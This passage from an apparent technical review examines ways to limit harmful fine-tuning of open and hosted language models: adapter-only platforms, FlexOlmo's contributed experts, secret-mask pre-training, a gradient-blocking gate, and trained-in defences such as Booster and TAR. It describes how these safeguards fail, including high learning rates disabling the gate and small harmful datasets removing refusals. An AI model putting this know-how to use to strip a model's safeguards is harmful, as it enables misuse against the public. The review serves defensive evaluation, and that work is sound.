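Microsoft still offers adapters for its built-in model, Phi Silica, but only as an experimental feature. Phi Silica is a small language model that runs on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a dedicated AI chip. According to Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica*, the developer submits training and test examples to a job on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The job usually takes 45 to 60 minutes and produces an adapter file to download. The developer's app then loads the file through a Windows programming interface, which attaches it to the computer's copy of Phi Silica.

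Microsoft (2025) says developers train about 1% of the model's weights. Its instructions do not specify a permitted rank or set of layers, or include a step for signing the adapter file. Microsoft tells developers to train against the latest version of Phi Silica but does not explain what happens to an adapter when Windows updates the model.

The access controls apply to the programming interface instead. Microsoft classifies Phi Silica as a limited-access feature, so a developer needs authorization or a token to use it. Microsoft introduced LoRA support in an experimental release of its Windows development kit. The company does not support experimental features in finished products and bars apps that use them from its store, so an outside developer can build and test an adapter but cannot publish an app with it there.

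Microsoft's own trial suggests that an adapter is enough for a narrow commercial task. Microsoft trained an adapter for Phi Silica to write multiple-choice questions for Kahoot!, a classroom quiz company, using 10,000 of about 13,000 examples generated by GPT-4o, a larger model. The adapter reduced the share of questions that broke fixed rules, such as length limits, by 75%. People who compared 2,350 pairs of questions without knowing their origin tended to prefer the adapted model's. Microsoft reports this as a "4.6X uplift" but does not give the underlying counts. A panel of AI judges found a smaller gap, preferring the adapted model in 22.5% of cases and the original in 14.5%.

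The same account describes LoRA as improving chosen tasks without affecting the model's overall abilities. Microsoft is more cautious in its instructions for developers, which are also more consistent with the research on adapters. It warns that a Phi Silica adapter trained only on sports may make the model perform poorly on other subjects, and that training data with gender stereotypes can cause the model to write sexist text.

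### FlexOlmo and contributed experts

FlexOlmo lets outsiders contribute billions of weights without changing the shared ones. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere (2025) designed it for organisations that have useful text, such as a news archive, but will not give it to a model developer.

FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it has several versions of its feed-forward layers, called experts. A router selects which experts process each token. The experts share attention layers.

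The process starts with a complete model trained on public data, whose feed-forward layers become the public expert. Each contributor copies this model, adds a second expert that starts as a duplicate of the public one, and trains it on private data while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. The training also adjusts a router vector, a list of numbers that determines which tokens go to the new expert. This vector starts as an average of numerical summaries of the contributor's documents. After training, the contributor hands over the new expert and its router vector, and keeps the data.

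To merge the contributions, the developer places the experts side by side and stacks their router vectors as the rows of a matrix R. If x is the model's internal representation of a token, the experts' scores are the entries of

s = Rx

and expert i receives the share

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

The layer multiplies the output of each of the highest-scoring experts by that expert's share and adds the results. Suppose x = (1, 2), the public expert's row is (1, 0) and a news expert's row is (0, 1). The scores are 1 and 2, so the public expert's share is 27% and the news expert's is 73%.

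The merged experts have never trained together, but they can work together because each was trained alongside the same frozen public expert. This also gives contributors a reason to keep the public expert frozen. If a contributor changed it during training, the resulting module would be suited to a model that nobody else has, and the only effect on the shared model would be the addition of a module that fits badly.

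The largest version of FlexOlmo that Shi and colleagues tested has 37 billion weights, 20 billion of which are active for any one token. Each expert has about four billion. Across 31 tasks, the merged model scored 41% higher, in relative terms, than the public model alone. Much of that gain presumably comes from data the public model never saw. FlexOlmo also scored 10.1% higher on average than earlier methods of merging separately trained models, which is a better test of the design. It also outperformed a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data at once with the same amount of computation.

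The researchers assembled the seven "private" collections themselves to approximate data that real owners might hold. Separate organisations with messier data and less experience training models might produce experts that don't work together as well.

A contributor who later wants to withdraw can have the expert and its row of R deleted. The rest of the model needs no further training.

### Checking what a user submits

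When a user returns only an adapter or an expert, the developer attaches it to its own copy of the original model, so the user cannot have altered the frozen weights in that copy. If the user returned a whole fine-tuned model, the developer would have to compare it with the original to find out which weights had changed.

The platform then only has to check the submission's format. Suppose it permits rank-32 adapters on a 4096 by 4096 matrix. A valid submission contains two tensors, 4096 by 32 and 32 by 4096, with 262,144 numbers in total. A replacement for the whole matrix would have 16,777,216 numbers, and a short program could reject it by its name or shape before loading anything. The platform can also measure the adapter's norm at this point, or limit its direction as Safe LoRA does.

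This check works however the user trained the adapter. Even if the user ignored every instruction or trained on an altered copy of the base model, the platform adds the submitted adapter to the original weights. Removing the adapter restores the released model exactly, provided the platform kept the two separate or saved an untouched copy of the original weights.

The platform must protect its copy of the base weights. Tinker does this by securing its servers. On a phone or laptop, protection depends on the operating system's security, because the device's owner has physical control of the machine. Some developers use protected hardware for this reason.

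### What the platform still has to screen

An adapter could meet the format and size limits of all these platforms and still remove a model's refusals. An operator concerned about behaviour therefore has to examine the training data, test the adapted model or filter its inputs and outputs.

Training data is hard to judge on a service as flexible as Tinker because an example's effect depends on the loss function, which the user writes. Chan and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that filters on fine-tuning may be easy to circumvent even on services with fewer options.

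Apple and Microsoft filter the model's inputs and outputs. Microsoft checks Phi Silica's prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Developers can loosen these filters, but Windows always blocks content at the highest severity level. An adapter cannot change the filter, which is separate from the model. But an adapter can teach the model to produce harmful text that the filter does not cover, such as reckless financial advice. In Apple's framework, an app similarly loaded an adapter together with "guardrails" that flag sensitive content. Apple otherwise left developers to evaluate their adapters for safety.

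Another problem with FlexOlmo is that a contributed expert can affect tokens unrelated to its subject. In the example above, doubling the news expert's row to (0, 2) raises its score from 2 to 4 and its share from 73% to 95%. The public expert now contributes very little to the answer, even though its weights have not changed. Testing each expert separately would miss this, so whoever merges the experts would need to test the combined model and perhaps limit the size of the router vectors. Chan and colleagues also worried that decentralized groups could combine separately trained parts into more models than any evaluator could keep up with.

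### When the base weights are available elsewhere

These platforms control only the copies they run. Tinker launched with open-weight models, including some from the Qwen and Llama families, so a customer who wants to change the frozen weights can download the same model and train it elsewhere. FlexOlmo's contributors need the public model to train an expert for it, so they can also alter their own copies, though not the version that the Allen Institute merges.

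Whether accepting only adapters is enough depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Apple needed to stop one app from changing a model that other apps on the same phone relied on, so it only had to control the phone's copy. A developer who fears that someone will retrain the model on private hardware has to consider every copy. Accepting only adapters doesn't reduce that risk unless the base weights are unavailable elsewhere or the developer has found a way to make training them unproductive.

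## Pre-training through a secret mask

A developer can also prepare the weights before release so that further training is unproductive, which protects every copy of the model. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose Private Mask Pre-Training (PMP). The developer trains only 70% of the model's weights and publishes all of them, but keeps secret the mask that identifies which ones it trained. Anyone should be able to use the released model, but only people who have the mask should be able to fine-tune it well. In the paper's tests, fine-tuning without the mask still worked, but less well, and the paper's theoretical explanation for this has a gap.

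### SOPHON and named domains

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of "non-fine-tunable learning", which has two goals. The model should keep its performance on its original task, and fine-tuning it for a restricted domain should require at least as many resources as training a new model from scratch.

Like IMMA, SOPHON simulates the user's fine-tuning in an inner loop. Each simulation runs for 50 rounds, with learning rates drawn from 0.000001 to 0.01, and the outer loop includes the error after every round in its objective. Updates that worsen performance on the restricted domain alternate with ordinary training on the original task.

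To lower p, the probability the model gives to the correct label, SOPHON minimises −log(1 − p). The gradient of this loss with respect to the label's score is p, so the updates shrink as p approaches zero. Maximising the usual loss, −log p, is the more obvious method, but its gradient is p − 1, which grows in size as the model gets worse, so training tends to diverge.

Deng and colleagues used SOPHON to make an image classifier hard to fine-tune on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. After 20 passes of fine-tuning, the unprotected model reached 84.8% accuracy and a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%. The SOPHON model reached 15.2%, where random guessing would give 10%. The protection lowered its accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) reported much weaker protection in a benchmark that used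 a different network and the same labels for permitted and restricted pictures. Fine-tuning the whole SOPHON model in that benchmark raised its accuracy on the restricted pictures from 24.8% to 72.9%.

SOPHON requires examples of whatever the developer wants to prevent. So does the method in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which is built into pre-training to make one subject, medicine, harder to learn later. PMP requires no such examples because it is supposed to hinder fine-tuning for every purpose. The developer therefore can't block another use while leaving Yoruba translation open to everyone, so a translator who wants the model to adapt well has to ask for the mask.

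### Choosing the mask

PMP builds on research into "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that can learn as well as the whole network. *EarlyBERT* (2021) reports that the mask marking such a subnetwork can settle early in training, and researchers have used this to save computation. Those masks select whole components of a network, whereas PMP's mask selects individual weights.

The developer starts from random weights and runs a warm-up of 500 training steps. At each step, PMP ranks all the model's weights by the absolute size of their gradients and gives the top 70% a 1 in the mask. A gradient of −0.8 therefore ranks above one of 0.3. PMP then compares the new mask with the previous one:

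overlap = (weights in both masks) / (weights in either mask)

If two masks each select seven of a model's ten weights and share six, they cover eight in total, so their overlap is 6/8 = 0.75. Two random masks that each select 70% of the weights would have an overlap of about 0.54. PMP keeps the first mask whose overlap stays at 0.99 or more for five steps. In a model with 1.1 billion weights, a mask selects about 770 million, and at an overlap of 0.99 only about 3.9 million of these change from one step to the next.

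The developer then fixes this mask, m, and throughout pre-training updates only the weights that m selects. The other 30% of the weights keep their random starting values, although they still take part in every computation. After training, the developer publishes all the weights but not the mask.

### Training with and without the mask

An authorized user receives the mask m from the developer and applies the same masked update during fine-tuning, which leaves the untrained 30% of weights unchanged. For a model with 1.1 billion weights, the mask is a file of about 138 megabytes at one bit per weight. An unauthorized user doesn't know which weights are which and usually changes both the trained and untrained ones, through full fine-tuning or a LoRA adapter. PMP's mask is supposed to be an advantage that users would want, whereas users give something up by complying with a published mask like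 FreezeAsGuard's.

ADALOC, a related scheme from *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), removes the values of a small set of important weights and gives them only to authorized users, who confine all later updates to those weights. Without those values, the model is close to useless, with an accuracy of 1.02% on a test with 100 classes. PMP, by contrast, publishes every value and hides only the record of which weights the developer trained, so anyone can run the model.

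Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of user on a PMP model the size of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. Authorized fine-tuning matched or beat full fine-tuning without the mask on every task. Some of the largest gaps were on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, and MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. But Wang and colleagues say the mask only partly makes up for the damage, so an authorized user may still do worse than someone who fine-tunes an ordinary model.

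Some of the advantage may come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones. The experiment did not include a user who froze a random 30% of the weights during fine-tuning, which would have been a useful comparison. Ordinary LoRA, which requires no secret, also beat full fine-tuning of the PMP model on both CoLA (65.96% against 61.64%) and MNLI (61.15% against 59.52%).

The scheme also depends on the mask staying secret. An authorized user can share the mask file, and the developer can't withdraw it. Wang and colleagues argue that outsiders could not infer the mask from gradient sizes because the distributions for trained and frozen weights overlap. However, their chart omits some of the data, mostly from the frozen weights, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

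### Results on TinyLlama

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues pre-trained two models of TinyLlama's size on the same text for the same number of steps, one with PMP and one without. They then fine-tuned both, without the mask, on *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of nine language tasks, most of which ask for one of two or three labels.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the ordinary model first and the PMP model second. The second column is the approximate score for always giving the most common answer.

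| Task | Constant answer | As released | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 50 | 50.69 / 50.80 | 80.62 / 72.13 | 83.14 / 76.03 |
| MRPC (do two news sentences mean the same?) | 68 | 31.62 / 40.20 | 71.08 / 63.97 | 71.32 / 69.36 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 63 | 36.84 / 38.66 | 82.10 / 74.66 | 86.51 / 78.20 |
| MNLI-matched (does one sentence follow from another?) | 33 | 36.77 / 32.81 | 66.91 / 61.15 | 71.17 / 59.52 |
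| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50 | 50.58 / 50.72 | 78.73 / 62.47 | 79.37 / 63.75 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 50 | 52.71 / 53.79 | 54.51 / 44.04 | 54.15 / 46.57 |

The PMP model did worse than the ordinary model after fine-tuning on every task. The largest effect was on QNLI, where LoRA improved the ordinary model by 28 points and the PMP model by 12. But on SST-2 and MNLI, full fine-tuning gave the PMP model about 78% of the improvement it gave the ordinary one, so "non-fine-tunable" is a strong term for the effect.

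Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. PMP again lowered most of the scores, but the ordinary GPT-2 often learned so little that PMP had little to suppress. On QNLI, for example, LoRA raised the ordinary model's score only from 49.35% to 51.58%.

The claim that PMP preserves the released model's abilities has much weaker support. Before fine-tuning, both TinyLlama models scored close to 50% on the balanced two-way tasks and close to 33% on MNLI, as they would by guessing. The ordinary model's 31.62% on MRPC is what a model would score by answering "no" every time. Two models that are guessing will score similarly even if one has learned much more about language.

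Wang and colleagues point to CoLA and MRPC, where the PMP model did better than the ordinary model before fine-tuning. On CoLA, it scored 63.66% against 37.01%. But in both tasks one answer is more common than the other, so a model can gain many points by guessing that answer more often. Glarou and Jaggi note that accuracy can stay near chance in small models, and instead measure the probability their models assign to the correct answer. Comparing the two TinyLlama models' loss on unseen text would have been another direct test.

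The models had very little chance to learn. Wang and colleagues pre-trained them for 20,000 updates, each on 32 blocks of 256 tokens, or about 164 million tokens in total. That is about 0.15 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 for Glarou and Jaggi's models. The peak learning rate was 0.00002, which is more typical of fine-tuning than of training from scratch. Wang and colleagues also used a single random seed.

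The main result may have a simpler explanation. PMP trains 30% fewer weights on the same data, so the model may just have learned less, which would give fine-tuning less to build on. The scores before fine-tuning are too close to chance to rule this out.

### Random masks and different mask ratios

Wang and colleagues also pre-trained a model with a random mask that covered the same 70% of the weights in number. Its scores were similar to those of the model with the selected mask before fine-tuning, but better on most tasks afterward. The choice of frozen weights therefore matters as well as the number.

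The selected mask could still have weakened pre-training more than the random one did. In a LLaMA-style model like this one, each word or word piece has its own vector of input weights. If a word doesn't occur in a batch of text, its input weights have a gradient of zero and come last in the ranking. PMP would therefore tend to freeze the input vectors of rare words at random values throughout pre-training, whereas a random mask would train about 70% of the numbers in each vector. The frozen vectors might make the PMP model harder to adapt, especially to a language that was scarce in the warm-up text, but this advantage over the random mask would not come from keeping the mask secret.

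Wang and colleagues also varied the share of weights that PMP trains and measured accuracy on QNLI. Fine-tuning helped the ordinary model a great deal but helped models trained with PMP only a little, at every share from 90% down to 50%. They chose 70% as the best compromise between limiting this benefit and preserving accuracy before fine-tuning. They call the ratio a "continuous control knob", but the drop they describe is abrupt rather than gradual. Freezing only a tenth of the weights has a surprisingly large effect, and repeating the test with other random seeds would show how reliable it is.

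### A gap in the theory

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the shape of the pre-training loss around the released weights. They assume that pre-training has brought the trained weights to their best values given the frozen ones, and that the loss is fairly flat along the trained weights but curves upwards along the frozen ones. Their proposition is that, under these assumptions, a small fine-tuning step without the mask raises the expected pre-training loss by at least cη², where η is the step size and c is a positive constant, provided the step has some chance of moving the frozen weights.

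The proof sketch approximates the loss L after one step. With g for the user's gradient, ∇L for the gradient of the pre-training loss and H for the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes the curvature,

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η(∇L · g) + (η²/2)gᵀHg

Wang and colleagues take the last term to be positive because the loss curves upwards along b. The middle term is zero for a, which has finished training, but not necessarily for b, which has never trained. They acknowledge that this term "has no guaranteed sign", yet conclude that the loss rises. That doesn't follow, because when η is small, η² is much smaller, so the middle term decides whether the loss rises or falls unless it is zero.

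A model with one trained weight and one frozen weight is enough to show the problem. Let the pre-training loss be

L(a, b) = 0.05a² + 2(b − 1)²

and let both weights start at 0, with b frozen. Since a is already at its best value, PMP leaves the model at (0, 0) with a loss of 2. The curvature is 0.1 along a and 4 along b, as the assumption requires. Now suppose a user without the mask fine-tunes on the same loss. The gradient is (0, −4), so one step moves b to 4η, and the loss becomes

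L = 2(4η − 1)² = 2 − 16η + 32η²

Curvature adds 32η² to the loss, but the 16η decrease is larger for every step size between 0 and 0.5. A step of 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.72, and a step of 0.25 lowers it to zero. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that, for losses that curve upwards in every direction, gradient descent makes progress at any step size below 2 divided by the largest curvature. The largest curvature here is 4, so the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

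The proposition needs a further assumption about the middle term. It would hold for small steps if ∇L · g were zero or negative on average and the curvature along the whole step were positive. The simplest way to ensure the first condition is to assume that the pre-training gradient is zero for b as well as for a, but that is hard to justify for weights still at their random starting values. The first condition could also hold if the user's task pushed b in the opposite direction from pre-training, but that depends on the task, and PMP is supposed to work for any task.

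Even the repaired proposition would not explain why PMP models are harder to fine-tune, because it measures the user's gain by the pre-training loss, while the user wants a lower loss on the new task. An ordinary model at a minimum of its pre-training loss has a gradient of zero for every weight, so a small fine-tuning step in any upward-curving direction raises its pre-training loss too, yet ordinary models fine-tune well.

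### How curvature could slow training

Steep curvature along b could still slow a user down by limiting the step size. Suppose the new task changes the best value of a from 0 to 1, so that the loss is 0.05(a − 1)² + 2(b − 1)². A user without the mask must keep the step size below 0.5, or b will overshoot its best value by more with each step. At a step size of 0.25, a covers 2.5% of its remaining distance per step and takes 28 steps to get halfway. A user with the mask can hold b fixed, choose a step size of 10, and bring a to its best value in one step.

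Earlier work relied on this kind of imbalance. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) analysed resistance to fine-tuning through the condition number. This is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and it is 40 in this example. Nguyen and colleagues show that a high condition number is not enough, because the loss can still fall quickly if the gradient is large near the released weights, as it is along b in this example. After one step at 0.25, the user without the mask has a loss of about 0.05, while the user with the mask can never get below 2 because b stays at 0. The mask speeds up training of a but prevents any improvement from b.

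Wang and colleagues plot the loss as evidence for their assumption about curvature. When they moved weights in a random direction, the loss stayed low if they moved only the trained weights but rose steeply if they moved all of them. This supports the assumption, but fine-tuning follows the gradient of the user's loss instead of a random direction, and the proof leaves open how that gradient behaves.

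Their experiments with different learning rates fit the theory less well. If curvature were the problem, the damage from each step would grow with η² and the progress with η, so a lower learning rate should reduce the damage for the same amount of progress. But the gap between the PMP and ordinary models stayed about the same across the three learning rates they tried. More passes through the data didn't close it either. One would expect both results if the PMP model had learned less during pre-training.

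### A handicap for unapproved training

PMP lets a user without the mask change every published weight, but a film-review classifier trained that way is right 76% of the time instead of 83%. Wang and colleagues want to stop others from profiting cheaply from a developer's model, and this handicap may be enough because a competitor would rather start from a model that adapts better. The developer could also use the mask to detect unapproved training in any copy it obtained, since authorized users leave the frozen 30% unchanged.

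Wang and colleagues also want to stop people from retraining models on harmful material, but handicapping fine-tuning is much less useful for that purpose. They didn't test PMP on harmful data, and their models had no safety alignment to lose. In other models, a few dozen examples were enough to remove refusals, so a user could lose a quarter of the usual benefit of fine-tuning and still have more than enough. If PMP works by slowing training, someone with enough knowledge may also be able to undo it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that this is possible for a broad class of methods that only slow fine-tuning. They still see a use for such methods in preventing accidental misuse, but PMP would equally handicap every harmless project whose author doesn't have the mask.

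## A gate that blocks gradients from harmful training examples

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang and colleagues propose a more selective defence than a secret mask. They add a small component to the model that lets harmless training examples change the weights but stops harmful ones from doing so. In their tests, the component blocked every harmful training example, but the developer had already used those examples to build or adjust it. It stops working if removed, and some harmless training can disable it.

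### The release it assumes

The design is for a partially protected open-weight release, in which the user can train everything except a small safety-critical part. Huang and colleagues list several ways to protect that part, such as freezing it, encrypting it, or merging it with neighbouring computation so it is hard to separate. They mostly assume the protection holds and study what the protected part could do.

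They consider a user with one 80-gigabyte graphics processor and about 100 harmful examples, who trains the exposed weights in the ordinary way. They exclude anyone who deletes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the protected part, arguing that this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That is true only if the protection is good, and their main experiments do not test this.

### Finding directions that harmful examples leave empty

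A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state, which every layer updates. The developer runs harmful questions and answers through the model and records the hidden states after the last transformer layer. Write each one as a row vector h. Together they occupy some directions and leave others empty, where a direction v is empty if hv = 0 for every recorded h. The empty directions form the common null space. The developer takes perpendicular unit vectors that span it, makes them the columns of a matrix V, and computes

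W = VVᵀ

Multiplying h by W keeps only the part of h that lies in the empty directions. The ratio

r = ‖hW‖/‖h‖

is therefore 0 for the recorded harmful states and usually larger for others. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers and the harmful ones all lie along the first axis, such as (1, 0) and (−2, 0). Then W = diag(0, 1), the matrix with 0 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For h = (0.6, 0.8), hW is (0, 0.8) and r is 0.8.

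The empty directions run out quickly. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so 4,096 independent states fill the space, and every token in every example adds a state. On one dataset, no empty directions were left after 13 examples. No combination of model and dataset in the study could use more than 91 examples before they ran out. To use 100, Huang and colleagues replace the empty directions with those in which the harmful states are smallest, using singular value decomposition to find them.

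### The cubic layer and its inverse

The gate sits after the last transformer layer. Its first step, the cubic layer, rescales each hidden state:

O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h

For h = (0.6, 0.8), the scale hWhᵀ is 0.64 and the output is (0.384, 0.512). The rest of the model could not use this distorted state, so a second step, the inverse adapter, restores it. If y is the cubic layer's output, then

h = y(yWyᵀ)^(−1/3)

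Here yWyᵀ is 0.512², or 0.262144, which is 0.64³. The inverse therefore divides y by 0.64 and returns (0.6, 0.8).

The reason for distorting the state and then restoring it is the effect on training. During the backward pass, a gradient G arrives at the cubic layer's output, and the layer passes back

(hWhᵀ)G + 2(Ghᵀ)hW

Both terms contain hW, so both are zero when hW is zero. A harmful example in the null space would then send no gradient to any earlier layer, so those layers would learn nothing from it.

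However, the inverse enlarges the gradient by exactly as much as the cubic layer shrinks it, because the two steps together return h unchanged and their combined derivative is therefore the identity. The exception is a state for which hW is exactly zero, since the cubic layer then outputs zero and the inverse cannot recover h. The two steps therefore cannot both block an example's gradient and preserve the model's output for it.

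In practice, a programmed rule blocks gradients by computing r for each example and setting the gradient to zero if r is at or below a threshold τ. The thresholds in the study ranged from 0.00044 to 0.0046. At the highest threshold, the rule would block a state of (1, 0.002), whose ratio is about 0.002, and pass (0.6, 0.8). Huang and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical approximation to exact blocking, needed partly because tiny leftover gradients can grow again as they propagate backward. But the rule would block the same examples without the cubic layer or the inverse.

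The gating rule, like the `requires_grad` flag, is part of the software that trains the model. The model gives the same answers with or without the gate, so a user who removes it loses no quality. Enforcement therefore depends entirely on the developer protecting the gate from removal.

Huang and colleagues sketch one form of protection, in which a single block is trained to compute both the inverse and the transformer layer after it. Removing the cubic layer would then break the model. They call this a preliminary feasibility check. The gate they tested comes after the last transformer layer, so it would have to be moved earlier. A block that reproduced the original computation exactly would also pass back the original gradient, for the same reason the inverse does, so the design would still need the programmed threshold.

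### What the tests measured

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on harmful examples from three datasets: JailbreakBench, HarmBench (called HarmfulBench in the paper) and the unsafe part of BeaverTails. The table gives attack success rates. Booster and Antibody are methods that train resistance into a model's ordinary weights.

| Model and dataset | Before training | After, no defence | After, Booster | After, Antibody | After, gate |
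|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 62% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 4% | 37% | 10% | 13% | 4% |
| Llama, BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 43.5% | 7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 5% | 29% | 9% | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen, BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 30% | 13.5% | 7% |

With the gate, training leaves every rate unchanged, and the design of the test guarantees this. On JailbreakBench and HarmBench, Huang and colleagues used the same 100 examples to build the gate and to train the model. On BeaverTails, they built the gate from 100 examples and used another 100 to set the threshold. In every case the threshold was the highest ratio among the developer's own harmful examples, which included the training data. The rule therefore blocked every example, so the layers in training received no gradient. The result confirms that the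 rule works as programmed, but it is little evidence of how the gate would handle harmful examples that the developer has never seen.

In the BeaverTails test on Qwen, harmful examples left out of the null-space calculation still tended to have lower ratios than harmless ones, so a threshold can catch some of them. But the study does not report attack success after training on harmful data that the developer did not have.

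All harmless examples passed the gate on JailbreakBench and HarmBench, but on BeaverTails only 79% passed for Qwen and 69% for Llama. Up to 31% of a user's harmless data would therefore have no effect on the layers before the gate. BeaverTails is probably harder because its harmless examples cover many of the same subjects as its harmful ones. If so, the gate would mainly hinder people who have good reasons to train on sensitive material, such as a charity adapting a model to answer questions about overdoses.

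Building the gate from more harmful examples widens its coverage but makes harmful and harmless examples harder to tell apart. With the threshold set to block 95% of the harmful BeaverTails examples, Qwen's gate let through all the harmless examples when it was built from about 200 harmful ones, but just over 60% of them when it was built from 500.

The experiments also trained only the last five transformer layers. A user who downloads the model could train all of them.

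### How harmless training can disable the gate

The matrix W never changes, but its inputs are hidden states from layers the user can train. As those layers change, a harmful example can produce a hidden state that the gate no longer detects as harmful. Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen by fixing the gate's threshold and training the model on harmless data unlike the data used to set the threshold. The gate blocked all harmful examples at the lower two of three learning rates, but the share of harmless examples it passed fell from 78% at the lowest rate to 59% at the middle rate. At the highest rate, it passed every example, harmful or harmless.

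A careless user could disable the gate by choosing a high learning rate, without changing the protected part or training on any harmful data. Training on ordinary instructions damaged the gate less, and it could still distinguish most harmful examples from harmless ones afterwards. In that test, however, Huang and colleagues readjusted the threshold during training, which a developer can't do for a downloaded copy.

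A company that hosts fine-tuning could keep the gate in place and adjust its threshold, as the design requires. But it could instead compute r for each example and remove the suspicious ones from the training data, without adding anything to the model.

### Training resistance into ordinary weights

Other methods protect no component and instead adjust all the weights before release, so that harmful fine-tuning makes little progress or ruins the model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen of them. Booster simulates one step of harmful training and penalises the progress it makes. If θ is the model's weights, θ' the weights after the simulated step, and L_harm the loss on harmful answers, its objective is roughly

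L = L_alignment + λ(L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ'))

A simulated step that lowers the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.5 adds 0.5λ to the objective. Antibody uses a related penalty and also trains the model to keep refusing after the simulated step. Its full version also reweights the user's examples during fine-tuning, which only a host can enforce. TAR simulates a longer run of harmful training, much as SOPHON does for image classifiers. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activations on harmful answers towards random noise, so later training has less to build on.

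Some methods let the harmful training succeed but make it damage the model's general abilities. SEAM, for instance, trains the model so that gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks point in opposing directions. If the harmful gradient is (1, 0) and the ordinary gradient is (−1, 0.5), a step of 0.1 that reduces the harmful loss raises the ordinary loss by about 0.1.

The method closest to the gate comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. It tries to block gradients using units that the model already has. In each layer of a Llama or Qwen model, many units pass a number u through the function

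SiLU(u) = u/(1 + e^(−u))

During training, the slope of this function multiplies the gradient that reaches the unit's weights. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.0004 at u = −10, so those weights barely change when the unit's input is very negative. Li and colleagues train a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material and note which units' inputs rise most. They then train the original model so that forbidden material drives those inputs far below zero. The method needs no special software after this training.

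The gate still lets much of the gradient through, though. In a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reduced the average gradient of the chosen units by about 24% on forbidden examples and 11% on permitted ones. Protection against fine-tuning was also uneven. After a short round of fine-tuning on hazardous biology, a protected model answered 34% of related multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 65% for an unprotected one. (Guessing would give 25%.) But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned a protected nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts about invented authors, it scored 92.9% on reproducing them, compared with 90.9% for an unprotected model. The defence had been trained on different facts about invented authors.

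### How long trained-in resistance lasts

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the fifteen defences, including Booster, to four models with seven or eight billion weights. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three learning rates. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they would be to someone making a harmful request. The score rose in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average.

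The score rose in every run, but the smallest rise was only 0.022, so this is weak evidence by itself. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence against the defence. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528. In most runs the score began to rise during the first pass, just as it did without a defence.

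One defence, VAA, did hold, keeping the Zephyr model's score below 0.07 throughout. But it had already reduced the model's average accuracy on four general tests from 66% to 43%, so it may have worked partly by making the model less able to give useful answers of any kind. Each result comes from a single training run, and even three passes is an arbitrary stopping point.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, reached similar conclusions using a different method. They searched over training settings for each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. On the same 0-to-1 scale, average harmfulness with Booster was within 0.04 of the undefended level for two of the three models tested. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The version of TAR released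 by its developers did somewhat better against the worst attack but scored about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

These tests simulate determined users, but the same defences look more useful against careless ones. Hossain and colleagues also tried much milder training, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned Booster's settings for this case, it reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A company that accidentally leaves a few harmful examples in its data could benefit from this defence if it can accept some loss of general ability.

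Casper and colleagues point out that papers introducing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas outside researchers have found that the best methods last for several hundred training steps. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), as few as ten unrelated examples have been enough to undo some leading methods for removing hazardous knowledge. In their work on the limits of slowing fine-tuning, Rosati and colleagues devised a method that provably slows it, but the guarantee covers only users who are not trying to get around the method.

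### Leaving the knowledge out

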